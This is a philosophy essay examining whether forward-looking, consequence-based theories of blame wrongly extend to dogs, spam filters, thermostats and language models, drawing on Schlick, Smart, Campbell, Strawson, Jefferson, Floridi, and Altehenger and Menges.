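# The objection that forward-looking blame applies to any modifiable system

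## Forward-looking blame and what it is meant to do

Forward-looking blame is blame justified by its good effects on later behavior or character. On this view, a teacher has reason to tell off a pupil for cheating if doing so makes the pupil less likely to cheat again. The main rival view appeals to desert, the idea that a wrongdoer merits blame for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not anything improves afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, forward-looking views were influential in the early twentieth century, had fallen out of favor by the century's last decades and have recently attracted new interest.

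The overextension objection is that forward-looking blame applies to systems nobody thinks are blameworthy, since correcting them brings the same sort of benefit that supposedly justifies blaming people. For example, a dog can learn to leave the dinner table alone, a spam filter can learn to let a colleague's messages through, and anyone can turn up a thermostat that keeps a house too cold.

### What blame is

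In ordinary speech, people blame a hurricane for a wrecked harbor or a cat for a broken vase. Philosophers almost always set this causal sense aside, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) does, and use the word for a response to a moral agent's bad action, attitude or character. The response usually has several parts. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house, the friend might judge that he did wrong and had no excuse, resent it, and tell him so. Philosophers disagree about whether the blame consists in the judgment, the emotion or the open rebuke.

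J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, treated blame as a judgment in a 1961 paper on free will, praise and blame. He began with "dispraise", which is grading someone low, much as a shopper grades one apple below another. A referee who writes that a young philosopher's prose is poor dispraises the philosopher without blaming anyone. Blame adds the implication that the person is responsible for the fault. But people can make this judgment without blaming. A criminal may see that his partner's crime was wicked and still admire the workmanship. R. Jay Wallace and others therefore hold that blaming requires feeling resentment, indignation or guilt. Yet it seems possible to blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling much about it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) take both kinds of counterexample seriously. They also raise a difficulty for accounts that define blame by its function, such as sending the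 wrongdoer a message, because some people blame in private and never show it.

Private blame is also awkward for a forward-looking theory. A rebuke is an act, so one can ask whether it did any good, but resentment that the friend keeps to himself has no obvious effect on the promise-breaker. In *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, Mason (2015) allows that Smart may be right about acts of blaming, but argues that blame in the more important sense is an attitude, and that attitudes resemble beliefs. Evidence makes it reasonable to believe that there is a tree outside the window, whether or not the belief is useful. Mason concludes that accounts of responsibility in terms of good results are misguided. The analogy with belief is strong for the judgment inside blame. It is weaker for the rebuke, and the classic forward-looking examples often involve schoolmasters and judges, who issue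 rebukes and penalties.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Other people hold an agent responsible when they blame the agent or demand an apology, whereas being responsible is a fact about the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to call a person responsible is to credit that person with certain powers and to see their behavior as an exercise of those powers. Most philosophers think that normal adults have these powers and that very young children and non-human animals lack them.

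Whether someone is responsible and whether others should treat them as responsible are separate questions. A woman may be fully responsible for a cruel remark, and her brother may still be right to let it pass at their mother's funeral. Treating someone as responsible might also do good even though that person is not responsible. Klampfer (2014), in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, quotes Neil Levy's warning against concluding that someone is responsible because treating them as responsible would do good.

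Being a fit target of blame, meaning the kind of creature that people can properly blame, is different from being blameworthy on a given occasion. An adult who breaks a vase because someone pushed her is not to blame for breaking it, but she is still a fit target and may do something blameworthy tomorrow. The overextension objection is about kinds of creature, since nobody exempts a dog from blame because that particular dog had an excuse. Philosophers who want to exclude dogs usually propose a capacity condition, which is an ability that every fit target must have, but they disagree about which ability it is.

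### Desert and future benefit

Defenders of desert and of forward-looking blame can start from the same minimal definition. On Klampfer's version, saying that someone is morally responsible for an act means that it is appropriate to single that person out for praise or blame because of it. The definition deliberately leaves "appropriate" open. A desert theorist explains it by what the person merits for having done wrong freely and knowingly, while a forward-looking theorist explains it by the effect that blame can be expected to have on the person's future conduct. Klampfer points out that this effect, too, is a fact about the agent, so the definition does not rule out the forward-looking reading. The forward-looking view still requires a past wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct, but it holds that the wrong cannot justify the blame by itself.

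Klampfer admits that desert is closer to the ordinary notion of responsibility, but one motive for giving it up is the old worry about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. To deserve something on some basis, the argument goes, a person must be responsible for that basis, and responsibility requires a free will that earlier causes do not settle. Nobody has such a will in a deterministic world, so nobody deserves anything, including blame. Philosophers have attacked every step of this argument, and Klampfer does not claim that the matter is closed. A forward-looking theorist does not need to settle it, because a scolding can still work if determinism is true, as one of the causes of what a person thinks and does.

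Klampfer's other main complaint is that nobody knows how to measure what people deserve. What they achieve, and even how hard they try, depends partly on native gifts and lucky circumstances. If they deserve credit or blame only for the part that comes from free choice, somebody has to separate that part from the rest. A forward-looking theorist has a different measuring problem, predicting what blame will do, but observation can at least help with that.

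### Schlick's question and Smart's two boys

Moritz Schlick was a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of interwar philosophers who hoped to dissolve traditional metaphysical problems by clarifying language. He treated free will as one of these problems in *Problems of Ethics*, published in German in 1930. According to Bonicalzi's reconstruction in *Free Will* (2024), Schlick reasoned that laws of nature describe what happens without forcing anyone to do anything, so a person acts freely as long as no compulsion stops them from doing what they want.

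Schlick then argued that people who ask who is responsible want to know whom to punish. *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (Campbell, 1951) quotes his book's description of punishment as "an educative measure". On his view, punishment gives the wrongdoer motives not to repeat the act and gives other people motives not to imitate it. Asking who is responsible therefore means looking for "the correct point of application of the motive", that is, the person whose motives punishment can influence.

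This reading gives definite answers in hard cases. If a man inherited his vicious tendencies from a great-grandparent, the great-grandparent can no longer be influenced and so is not considered. If a robber forces a clerk at gunpoint to open the safe, the motives to change are the robber's. Schlick thought people are reluctant to punish those with severe mental disabilities because threats and promises would be futile. He also thought retaliation for its own sake had no place in a cultivated society. Schlick was writing about punishment here, and Klampfer is right that blame is more than a mild form of punishment, since blame may be appropriate where punishment is not. Schlick's reasoning applies to blame only to the extent that blame also gives people motives.

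Smart applied the same idea to a schoolroom, in a passage that Jefferson (2019) quotes in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*. Tommy is so stupid that he will neglect his homework whether the schoolmaster threatens him, coaxes him or leaves him alone. But threats and promises can influence a lazy boy. Smart granted that the lazy boy's environment might entirely determine whether he does his homework, but the threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment. So it makes practical sense to hold the lazy boy responsible but not Tommy, and even a convinced determinist can say so.

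Schlick's and Smart's view is called the moral influence theory, which holds that people are responsible if praise and blame can improve how they act. On this theory, that influence is both the reason for blaming the lazy boy and what makes him, unlike Tommy, a fit target of blame. A theorist can keep influence as the reason for blame but explain differently who is a fit target. Manuel Vargas does this with a separate account of what a responsible agent must be able to do.

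In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart (1973) dismisses talk of "the responsibility" for an outcome as metaphysical nonsense and asks instead, "Whom would it be useful to blame?" His example is the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The blacksmith's slip was very wrong, in Smart's sense of having terrible results, but blaming him heavily might only make him neurotic, and then more horses would be badly shod. A general who lost the battle by getting drunk, however, would be worth blaming a good deal. Smart relies on a distinction drawn by Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, between the usefulness of an action and the usefulness of praising or blaming it, which lets him say without contradiction that an act was very wrong but hardly blameworthy.

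### Each act of blame, or the whole practice

On Smart's original account, each act of blame must be justified by its own effects. Suppose a customer insults a waiter, and a stranger at the next table rebukes the customer. The customer, who despises the opinions of strangers, learns nothing. If nobody else in the room learns anything either, the rebuke had no justification on this account.

Vargas and Jefferson ask instead whether the practice of holding people responsible, over time and on balance, makes people better than some other practice would. The customer can then be blameworthy even though this rebuke had no effect on him, because he is generally open to blame from people he respects. Vargas adds that even indignation that influences nobody can help keep the practice stable, so silent resentment may have a role too. People also don't have to think about results while blaming. Jefferson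 compares this with Peter Railton's point that people sometimes serve a goal better by not aiming at it, and concedes that whether this holds for blame is an empirical question.

If benefits to everyone count, as they do on the wider view, then blaming someone whom blame cannot help might still be worthwhile because of its effect on others. Jefferson sees this danger and does not claim to remove it entirely. The dead are a problem for both the wider and the narrower view. Campbell pointed out, against Schlick, that people regularly hold the dead responsible, though no punishment can reach them. Jefferson answers that the dead were blameworthy while they lived but, strictly speaking, no longer are, which many readers will see as a serious drawback of the theory.

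### Better behavior, or better moral agency

Smart's schoolmaster blames pupils to get the homework done. Jefferson thinks this aim is too narrow. Like Vargas, Victoria McGeer and Richard Arneson, Jefferson thinks blame should develop moral agency, meaning sensitivity to moral reasons and willingness to act on them. Two pupils might both stop cheating after a reprimand, but the first is afraid of getting caught again, while the second has come to see that cheating was unfair to the rest of the class. A reprimand meant only to change behavior has succeeded equally with both pupils, whereas one meant to develop moral agency has succeeded with the second and, at best, made a start with the first.

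The choice of aim is independent of the choice between single acts and a whole practice, and it bears more directly on the overextension objection. Moving from single acts to a whole practice does not exclude dogs, because dog training is also a practice that works on balance. Changing the aim might exclude them. Jefferson argues that it does, because trainers want to change the dog's behavior and do not expect it to understand why what it did was wrong.

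A deeper complaint, from P. F. Strawson, is that good effects on behavior are "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1962) uses the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much if it was an accident, but normally only a deliberate act calls for full resentment. To take the objective attitude, by contrast, is to see someone as a thing to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson says we can fight or even negotiate with a person we see wholly in this way, but we cannot quarrel or reason with them. Jefferson replies that resentment and guilt may be part of what makes blame effective, so a forward-looking theorist has every reason to keep them. It is doubtful that this answers Strawson, because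 the justification would still be usefulness.

### How the test systems change

A modifiable system is anything whose later behavior someone can change by acting on it, whether or not it learns. A simple example is a thermostat, which compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on or off. Someone can change what it does by moving the set point, but it does not learn from leaving the room cold, and scolding it has no effect.

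Common spam filters learn from users' corrections. Such a filter scores each message by features such as its words and sender, and when users label messages as junk or wanted, the labels change how much each feature counts. After enough corrections, the filter sorts similar messages differently, though nobody has rewritten its rules by hand. A dog learns from consequences. It repeats what has brought food or attention and does less of what has brought something unpleasant, which is why Campbell could use a dog as an example against Schlick.

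A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, and it can change in two ways. When a user tells it that its last answer was wrong, the correction becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next answer. That answer is often better, although the numerical weights inside the model do not change. The improvement ordinarily disappears once that text is gone, unless the system has stored a note of it to feed back in later. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that the weights change and the new behavior carries over into later conversations. The thermostat has no counterpart to the first kind of change, in which the words one would use to rebuke a person can alter what the model does next.

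With children, adults mix several methods. In Jefferson's example, Jane has kicked Jimmy, and her parent explains that kicking is wrong, asks how she would like it, and perhaps takes away half an hour of computer games. When a one-year-old hits a playmate, an adult just says "no" and moves the child's hand away. Adults also respond to explanations and penalties, but they can dispute the blame as well. The man who failed to turn up on moving day may say that his daughter was in the hospital, in which case his friend should withdraw the blame.

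## The overextension argument, premise by premise

Thermostats, spam filters, dogs, language models, children and adults can all do better after somebody corrects them. The overextension objection turns this fact into an argument against forward-looking blame:

1. Blame is justified whenever it is likely to improve the target's later behavior.
2. Correction improves the later behavior of dogs, spam filters and thermostats.
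3. Blaming dogs, spam filters and thermostats is not justified.
4. So it is false that blame is justified whenever it is likely to improve the target's later behavior.

This version has a gap because premise 1 is about blame and premise 2 is about correction, which people can do without blaming. Someone who turns up a thermostat, for example, corrects it without blaming anyone. The conclusion follows only if blame would also bring about the improvement. The word "justified" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that blame would do some good or that the target is fit to receive it.

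### Who holds that improvement is enough

Few philosophers would accept premise 1 exactly as it stands. Smart, for instance, would also consider the bad effects of blame, since his blacksmith might shoe horses worse after a scolding. But scolding a dog has few bad effects, so adding a condition about them would not exclude dogs.

In other respects the premise is close to what moral influence theorists have written. Klampfer proposes that someone is responsible for an act "just in case" praise, blame, reward or punishment for it would do good by improving people's future moral performance. He also quotes Richard Arneson's revision of Smart, on which "influenceability" makes someone a fit object of praise and blame. A person is influenceable if blaming her for an act would change how likely she is to repeat it. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, describes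 such accounts as setting a low bar for responsible agency. An agent needs only the capacity to adjust its behavior to sanctions and rewards, which dogs have.

Arneson's term "agents" excludes fewer of the simpler systems than it might seem to. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) adopt the philosopher Christian List's minimal definition of an intentional agent. Such an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the capacity to act on both. They count many animals as agents in this sense and assume that many existing AI systems qualify too.

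Klampfer's phrase "moral performance" is more promising but ambiguous. If it means behavior that matters morally, then a dog that stops biting children has improved its moral performance. If it means the performance of a moral agent, the theorist needs to explain what a moral agent is before applying the theory, and influenceability was supposed to be that explanation.

### Campbell's dog

Campbell used the objection in 1951 against Schlick. Schlick had not defined moral responsibility exactly, so Campbell proposed on his behalf that a man is responsible for an act if reward and punishment can favorably affect his motives for future behavior. Campbell tested this definition on ordinary judgments because Schlick claimed to be explaining what people ordinarily mean by "responsibility."

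In his example, a dog runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well influence its motives the next time meat is within reach. Schlick's analysis therefore implies that people should hold the dog morally responsible, but they plainly do not.

The dog is a better example against Schlick than a thermostat would be, because his account is about motives, which a thermostat lacks. The dog wants the chops, and punishment gives it a competing motive, which is how Schlick thought punishment works on a human thief. He therefore could not exclude the dog by saying that it has no motives for punishment to influence.

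Campbell thought nobody holds the dog responsible because people suppose that it "couldn't help it", since what it did was one link in a continuous chain of causes and effects. They usually believe that human beings, unlike the dog, can choose otherwise even when everything leading up to the choice is the same. Campbell called this contra-causal freedom, and he took the dog as evidence that responsibility requires it.

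Campbell's example of the dog is more convincing than his explanation that it lacks contra-causal freedom. Suppose that an undetermined event in the dog's brain settled whether it took the chops or went back to its basket. The dog could then have done otherwise with exactly the same past, but it is hard to imagine its owner holding it responsible on learning this. Campbell could reply that responsibility requires more than contra-causal freedom. But then the dog also lacks something else, which might be enough to explain why nobody blames it.

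Campbell also relied on common sense, but as Bonicalzi notes, numerous scholars have since argued that the ordinary idea of free will supports him much less clearly than he thought. A forward-looking theorist can therefore admit that the dog example is a problem without accepting contra-causal freedom as the solution.

### Enough for blame, or only required for it

According to premise 1, likely improvement is enough to justify blame. Someone could instead hold that likely improvement is necessary but not sufficient, as good eyesight is for getting a driver's license. The dog is no objection to this view, because the view doesn't imply that everything is blameworthy if blaming it is useful.

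Campbell used the example of dead wrongdoers against the claim that improvement is required, and the example of the dog against the claim that improvement is enough. He also argued that people blame a criminal less if he had a terrible childhood, even though there is no reason to think he is harder or easier to influence than other criminals.

Klampfer's "just in case" means "if and only if", so his definition makes improvement both sufficient and necessary. He accepts three results that most people will find awkward: nobody ought to blame a person whom blame cannot improve, some wrongdoers will get away with little or no blame, and there is no sense in blaming the dead. All three follow from the claim that improvement is necessary. In accepting them, he points out that people already tolerate quite large differences between the sentences that courts give for similar offenses. This comparison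 does not help with the dog, because those differences are between offenders whom a court has already found guilty.

Bonicalzi defends Schlick by suggesting that influence need only be possible in theory. Campbell had considered a similar reading but thought Schlick could not adopt it, because the point of Schlick's theory was to control future conduct. Even if Schlick could adopt it, it could only help explain how the dead can be responsible. It would still include the dog, since punishment that influences the dog in fact can also do so in theory. If possible influence is enough for responsibility, the theory covers more animals than before, including wolves that no human will ever meet.

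The simplest reply would be to treat improvement as necessary for blame but not sufficient. The theory would then be incomplete until its defenders said what the other requirements are.

Campbell also gave the example of a sincere but muddleheaded man who makes great sacrifices to do what he takes to be his duty, and endangers the public by doing it. Most people would feel entitled to put pressure on his motives to make him stop, which is punishment in Schlick's purely educational sense. But they would not think he was morally wicked, and they might even admire him. This case, too, counts against the claim that improvement is enough. A capacity condition might not exclude the man, however, because he may have every ability that other adults have. He seems instead to have the excuse that he was honestly mistaken, whereas nobody looks for an excuse for the dog.

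### Correcting a spam filter

Correction obviously improves a dog or a thermostat. The improvement in the spam filter is easier to see with an example, because it is a change in a few numbers.

Suppose a filter keeps count of the messages that its user has labeled. So far it has counted 100 spam messages and 100 good ones. The word "invoice" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 5 of the good ones. Suppose also that, before looking at the words, the filter treats a new message as equally likely to be spam or good. The probability that a message containing "invoice" is spam is then

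(0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

The user is a bookkeeper. She finds 20 new messages from clients in the junk folder, all containing the word "invoice", and marks them as good. The filter has now counted 120 good messages, and 25 of them contain the word. Its frequency in good mail has gone up from 5 percent to about 21 percent, so the probability of spam becomes

(0.40 × 0.5) / (0.208 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

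If the filter sends everything above 0.8 to the junk folder, and "invoice" is the only word that matters, the next invoice will reach the inbox. Real spam about invoices will also get through more easily. For a bookkeeper the change is probably still an improvement, and premise 1 requires only that improvement is likely.

The bookkeeper's feelings make no difference to the result. She adds the same 20 to the same count whether she is furious or bored when she marks the messages. If she shouts at the screen and marks nothing, the probability stays at 0.89.

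### Why blaming them seems wrong

Premise 3, that blaming dogs, spam filters and thermostats is not justified, rests mainly on widely shared judgments about cases. In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) assumes that computers and cars are not moral agents. Dogs playing in a park may be agents of some sort, and they follow tacit rules, but not moral ones. On this view, only moral agents are appropriate targets of resentment and the other reactive attitudes.

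Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "justified" means. If it means only that blame would do some good, an owner whose scolding works is justified in scolding the dog, and premise 3 is false. If it means that the target is fit to receive blame, premise 3 is much more plausible. But then premise 1 has to mean that likely improvement makes something a fit target of blame, or "justified" would have different senses in the two premises. Schlick and Smart are committed to that stronger claim, because they used influence to explain who is responsible.

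Altehenger and Menges argue that people have some reason to extend their blaming practices to AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They add that this reason could exist even if AI systems cannot be blameworthy. The objection does not apply to their position, since they do not infer that a machine is blameworthy from the fact that blaming it is useful.

Premise 3 omits children because people do blame them up to a point. They are still a problem for a theory based only on influence. Jefferson, who defends a forward-looking theory, points out that if responsibility were proportional to how easily someone can be influenced, children would be more responsible than adults.

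### Modifiable, and modifiable by blame

An obvious reply to the whole argument is that scolding a thermostat does nothing. Premise 1 applies only when blame is likely to bring an improvement. We improve a thermostat by turning its dial, so the premise gives us no reason to blame it.

The reply is correct, so the objection is too broad when aimed at every modifiable system. A forward-looking theory of blame applies, at most, to systems whose later behavior would change if they were blamed. A bicycle with a squeaky chain is modifiable, but the theory doesn't apply to it because the change comes from oil rather than blame.

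If forward-looking blame applies only to systems that blame can modify, it doesn't apply to the thermostat or to the ordinary spam filter, which responds only to labels. It still seems to apply to the dog, because a cross voice can deter it from taking the chops, and to the language model, because its next answer often improves after a complaint. It obviously still applies to children and adults.

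For blame to change an AI system's behavior, according to Altehenger and Menges, the system would have to recognize it as blame and process it in a way that led to the change. They describe two ways this could happen. In one, the system registers a number of blaming responses and alerts a human supervisor, who assesses them and, where appropriate, changes the system's priorities. In the other, the system trains on many examples of blame and then uses new instances to update itself. They see no obstacle in principle to either, since treating blame as feedback is a form of learning. A machine might even respond better than people do, because it would not relapse through weakness of will or look for someone else to accuse.

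When blame changes a machine by prompting a supervisor to modify it, the change is weak evidence that the machine itself responds to blame. If drivers complain about a car's brakes and engineers redesign them, only the engineers respond to the complaints. Systems that learn directly from blame are a bigger problem for the forward-looking theorist, because the blame changes them without a human deciding what to do about it.

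### The thermostat that responds to shouting

Even for the thermostat, the reply depends on how manufacturers build thermostats. One could be built with a microphone, so that any sound above a certain volume permanently lowers its set point by one degree. Suppose the dial has broken off, so the owner has no easier way to adjust it. One morning she wakes up in a bedroom at 24 degrees and shouts at the thermostat that it is a disgrace to heat an empty kitchen all night. The set point drops to 23, and the next night is more comfortable.

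Here the shouting did improve the thermostat's later behavior, and the owner can expect it to work again. If shouting reproaches counts as blame, then by premise 1 she was justified in blaming the thermostat. Yet it is hard to believe that adding a cheap microphone can make a thermostat a proper target of blame. The owner has found an odd way to operate the heating, and Strawson contrasted this sort of management with blame.

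A defender might object that the thermostat responds to noise, since a slammed door would have lowered the setting just as well. The defender might add that blame improves something only if it works as blame, and that here it worked as a loud sound.

This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a thermostat that has a speech classifier instead of a volume sensor. The classifier is software trained on recordings that people have labeled as reproaches or as something else. Singing no longer affects the set point, but a quiet "you've wasted heat again" lowers it by a degree. In a thin sense, this thermostat recognizes blame as blame, since it sorts reproaches from other speech and changes its behavior accordingly. It still does not seem to be a fit target of blame.

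The defender can require recognition in a richer sense, in which the target has to understand that someone is accusing it of doing wrong. That may well be the right requirement. But understanding an accusation is an ability, so requiring it adds a capacity condition, and likely improvement would no longer be enough.

If the owner felt no resentment and did not judge the thermostat responsible for anything, a defender could also deny that she was really blaming it. But some owners would be furious, and forward-looking theorists accept much the same pretence with children. Jefferson observes that adults who hold small children responsible are often play-acting to some extent, trying to convey how serious the matter is without feeling resentment. The classifier responds to an acted reproach as readily as to a sincere one. If the good results come from the performance, a theorist who justifies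 blame by its results needs some further reason to require sincerity.

### What a defender can deny

The thermostat with the classifier closes the gap between correction and blame, because there the reproach itself does the correcting. The argument can then proceed without dials or labels: blame is likely to improve this system, blaming it is not justified, and so likely improvement is not enough. A defender of forward-looking blame has several ways to resist it:

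- Deny that blaming such systems is unjustified, and accept that the boundary of responsibility lies further out than people think. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, goes some way in this direction by arguing that robots able to follow moral rules reliably would be morally responsible agents. Anyone who objects to having them in the moral community can add a requirement such as sentience.
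- Deny that likely improvement is enough, and add a capacity condition. The candidates include reasons-responsiveness, moral sensitivity, which Vargas claims draws the line in exactly the right place, and the ability to take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.
- Deny that training a dog or adjusting a filter brings the kind of improvement that justifies blame. On this reply, blame has to change its target by giving it reasons, and rewards, penalties and new settings work in some other way.
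- Deny that blame is justified when something else would work better. A thermostat with a working dial gives nobody a reason to shout, and developers who can fine-tune a language model may have little reason to scold it.

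## Accepting the result: blame as behavior shaping with no special boundary

A defender of forward-looking blame can accept that the theory applies to dogs and machines, and deny that this is a problem. On this view, blame is one way of shaping behavior, along with treats, fines and dials, and it suits anything it works on rather than a special class of beings. The reason people do not scold ordinary thermostats is that scolding has no effect on them. If someone built a thermostat that improved after a scolding, scolding it would make sense.

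The reply extends an old explanation of excuses. The kind of philosopher Strawson calls an "optimist" thinks blame is out of place in cases such as compulsion and insanity because it generally regulates behavior well only in their absence. A defender who accepts the result exempts the thermostat because blaming it would do no good, which is also why Schlick's theory exempts the clerk at gunpoint.

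### Smart, Dennett and a guide dog

Parts of this reply are easier to find than a full statement of it. Smart understood praise and dispraise as grading, which can apply to anything. People praise buildings and loyal pets, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* notes. A buyer can also dispraise a thermostat for reading two degrees high. Smart explained responsibility in terms of influence, which does not depend on being human either. According to Jefferson, he also wanted to rid blame of every belief and emotion that he thought relied on a will free of earlier causes. But his schoolroom example distinguishes one boy from another, so it does not settle whether he would have held the dog responsible.

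Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, also explains responsibility by the purpose of holding people responsible. According to Gogoshin's 2024 paper, Dennett starts from criminal punishment. The threat of punishment deters people who are even approximately rational, and those who comply belong to a "moral agents club" whose members share the benefits of cooperation. Nobody has to work out how far a person made himself what he is. People hold one another responsible, "within limits we take care not to examine too closely", and get more responsible behavior in return.

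Dennett's view comes close to accepting the result, because it bases the status of a responsible agent on what people gain by granting it. But he limits that status to agents that a threat can deter before they break a rule. A dog usually has to break the rule and suffer for it first. A language model can follow a rule that it has only read, though it is unclear what the model would have to lose by breaking it.

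According to Balogh (2019), John Sullins, who writes on the ethics of robots, regards a guide dog as morally praiseworthy in itself, along with its breeder and trainer, and sees a parallel with robots. Balogh takes this view to imply that the dog has some moral responsibility. The step from praise to responsibility is weak, since people also praise paintings without holding them morally responsible.

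### Moral agents that nobody blames

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders only partly support the view that there is no special boundary. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In their account, an agent has to respond to its surroundings, change its own state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. Whether it is a good one depends on a threshold that people set.

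Floridi's later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, applies the account to a mail filter and a thermostat. The filter might count as morally good if it misfiles no more than a fixed share of messages. With a limit of 2 percent, it could misfile up to 10 messages out of 500 and still be morally good. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify, but a hospital thermostat could if it tracked the well-being of patients and revised its own criteria for heating the ward.

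These verdicts depend on what an observer can see. The filter appears to change its own rules to a user who sees only the mail going in and out, but a programmer who reads the code can see that it follows the same rules throughout and that only the stored numbers change. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, adopts the programmer's view and argues that if the table that controls an agent is unmodifiable from the designer's point of view, the agent is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

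Floridi nevertheless thinks it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent. He separates accountability, which is being the source of some good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog is a moral agent because it saves lives, but it is not responsible, since it treats the search as a game. When an artificial agent does harm, he thinks people should monitor and modify it, disconnect it or delete it. He compares this to raising the banks of a river, which does not punish the river. He accepts that people may correct anything that does harm, but reserves blame for a smaller group.

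### What blame could achieve with an AI system

Altehenger and Menges are prepared to extend blame itself. They assume that blaming has several valuable functions, by which they mean good effects. They also assume that people have some reason to extend the practice to a new kind of entity if blaming it would still have enough of these effects. They then go through the effects one at a time.

They first set aside retribution, which means giving the guilty what they deserve. They see nothing good in harming the guilty for its own sake, and they doubt that blame could harm an AI system. Harm seems to require causing pain, frustrating a desire, setting back an interest or lowering someone's quality of life. They think present systems feel no pain. They allow that these systems may have desires, but see no reason to think blame would frustrate those desires.

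Changing the target's behavior is the effect that matters most to a forward-looking theory, and the paper's treatment of it is dated. The journal accepted the paper in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and Altehenger and Menges expected machines that learn from blame at some point in the future. Language models now routinely change their next answer after a complaint, so this part of their case is stronger than they supposed. Their suggestion that a machine would not relapse is weaker, because a correction made in conversation usually does not last.

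Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong with an act. When someone complains that a friend told a mean joke about him, the friend has a chance to explain herself or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought such an exchange was implausible with the AI systems of the time. They wrote that ChatGPT could not explain or justify how it came to its decisions, and that it was unclear whether anyone could forgive it. A language model in 2026 can produce a detailed defense of a decision and withdraw it under questioning. But the defense may not match the process behind the decision, so this ability resolves only part of their doubt.

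But they also have an argument that does not depend on progress in AI. People still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can no longer answer, and the discussion sharpens their own moral judgment. In the same way, people could discuss a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

They use the car example again in their account of protest, which draws on Matt Talbert and Angela Smith. On this view, to blame someone is to put on record that the victim did not deserve such treatment. Talbert thinks protest is largely for the protester and fellow sufferers, so it makes sense to protest against a dictator who will never hear about it. Pedestrians can likewise stand up for their safety whether or not the car understands them.

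David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas argue that blame also works as a signal. Someone who objects angrily to a racist joke shows the victim and the bystanders that she rejects the racism. Such reactions are nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake, so they give onlookers reliable information about her. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who blames the robot shows solidarity with the customers it keeps waiting.

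The last effect comes from Tim Scanlon's account of blame as a change in a relationship after the other party has damaged it. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which a butler must draw up the staff plan carefully. Suppose a program takes over the job, and its users train it to put the plan before everything else. After working well for a long time, it starts searching the internet for bargains instead, and its faulty plans cause quarrels and dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a replacement. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame, just as they would if the employer gave a careless butler's duties to someone else. They also compare the users to donors who give less to a charity after it misuses their money, and to owners who no longer want to play with a pet that has hurt them.

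They conclude that these effects give people some reason to blame AI systems even if the systems are not blameworthy. Elsewhere, though, they and Peter Schulte argue that robots can be blameworthy. Blaming someone who is not blameworthy is normally unfair, partly because blame hurts, but this objection loses its force if blame cannot hurt a machine.

A remaining worry is that blaming the car lets its manufacturer escape blame. Altehenger and Menges reply that sometimes no human is blameworthy, and that sometimes the victim needs support at once while the real culprit is absent. The second reply fits poorly with their account of protest. If people can protest against an absent dictator, they can support an injured pedestrian by protesting against an absent manufacturer, and blaming the car adds little.

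### Blame that needs no response

Protest and signaling are awkward for the view that people withhold blame from thermostats only because it does not work on them. These kinds of blame can serve their purpose without changing their target. Suppose a landlord has locked a thermostat at 14 degrees and an elderly tenant is shivering. Her neighbors gather in the hallway and denounce the thermostat. This shows her that they are on her side and reminds them that nobody should leave an old woman in the cold. Their blame has these benefits even though the thermostat has no microphone or speech classifier that would let it respond.

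Altehenger and Menges would exclude the thermostat, because they discuss only systems that have goals and some representation of the world. But that limit comes from their choice of subject, not from their account of protest. Most people would say the neighbors are really blaming the landlord. They might also say that pedestrians who denounce a car are really blaming someone else.

The examples of the dead and the dictator show only that blame can make sense when its target does not hear it. Slaveholders could have understood the accusation while they were alive, and the dictator could understand it if it reached him, so neither example shows that blame makes sense when its target could never have understood it.

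A narrower account of protest would help. In Gogoshin's summary, people who protest challenge a moral claim implicit in the wrongdoer's behavior. A driver who races through a crosswalk acts as if pedestrians did not matter, whereas a locked thermostat's behavior implies no such claim. But a defender who requires that the target be able to make such claims, even implicitly, has added a capacity condition and is no longer simply accepting the result.

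Philosophers also disagree about whether the benefits exist. Jefferson, whose theory counts effects on everyone involved, argues that blaming those who are not responsible does not in practice improve other people's moral agency. Altehenger and Menges think that blaming a car can help people reason better about morality. This is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a car and a man with severe dementia. Blaming him to teach others a lesson would wrong him, and onlookers might learn to be cruel.

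### Robots as ideal moral agents

Gogoshin supports the reply in another way, by examining how blame affects people. In the 2021 paper, Gogoshin considers a man who has promised to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him another reason to keep promises, which is that resentment is unpleasant. It does not reveal the reason he ignored, because he already knew that he had promised. Yet breaking the promise would have been just as wrong if the friend had never found out why he stayed away. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly affects only behavior, by making wrongdoing unpleasant, and that it can accompany a moral reason but cannot directly make anyone more responsive to that reason.

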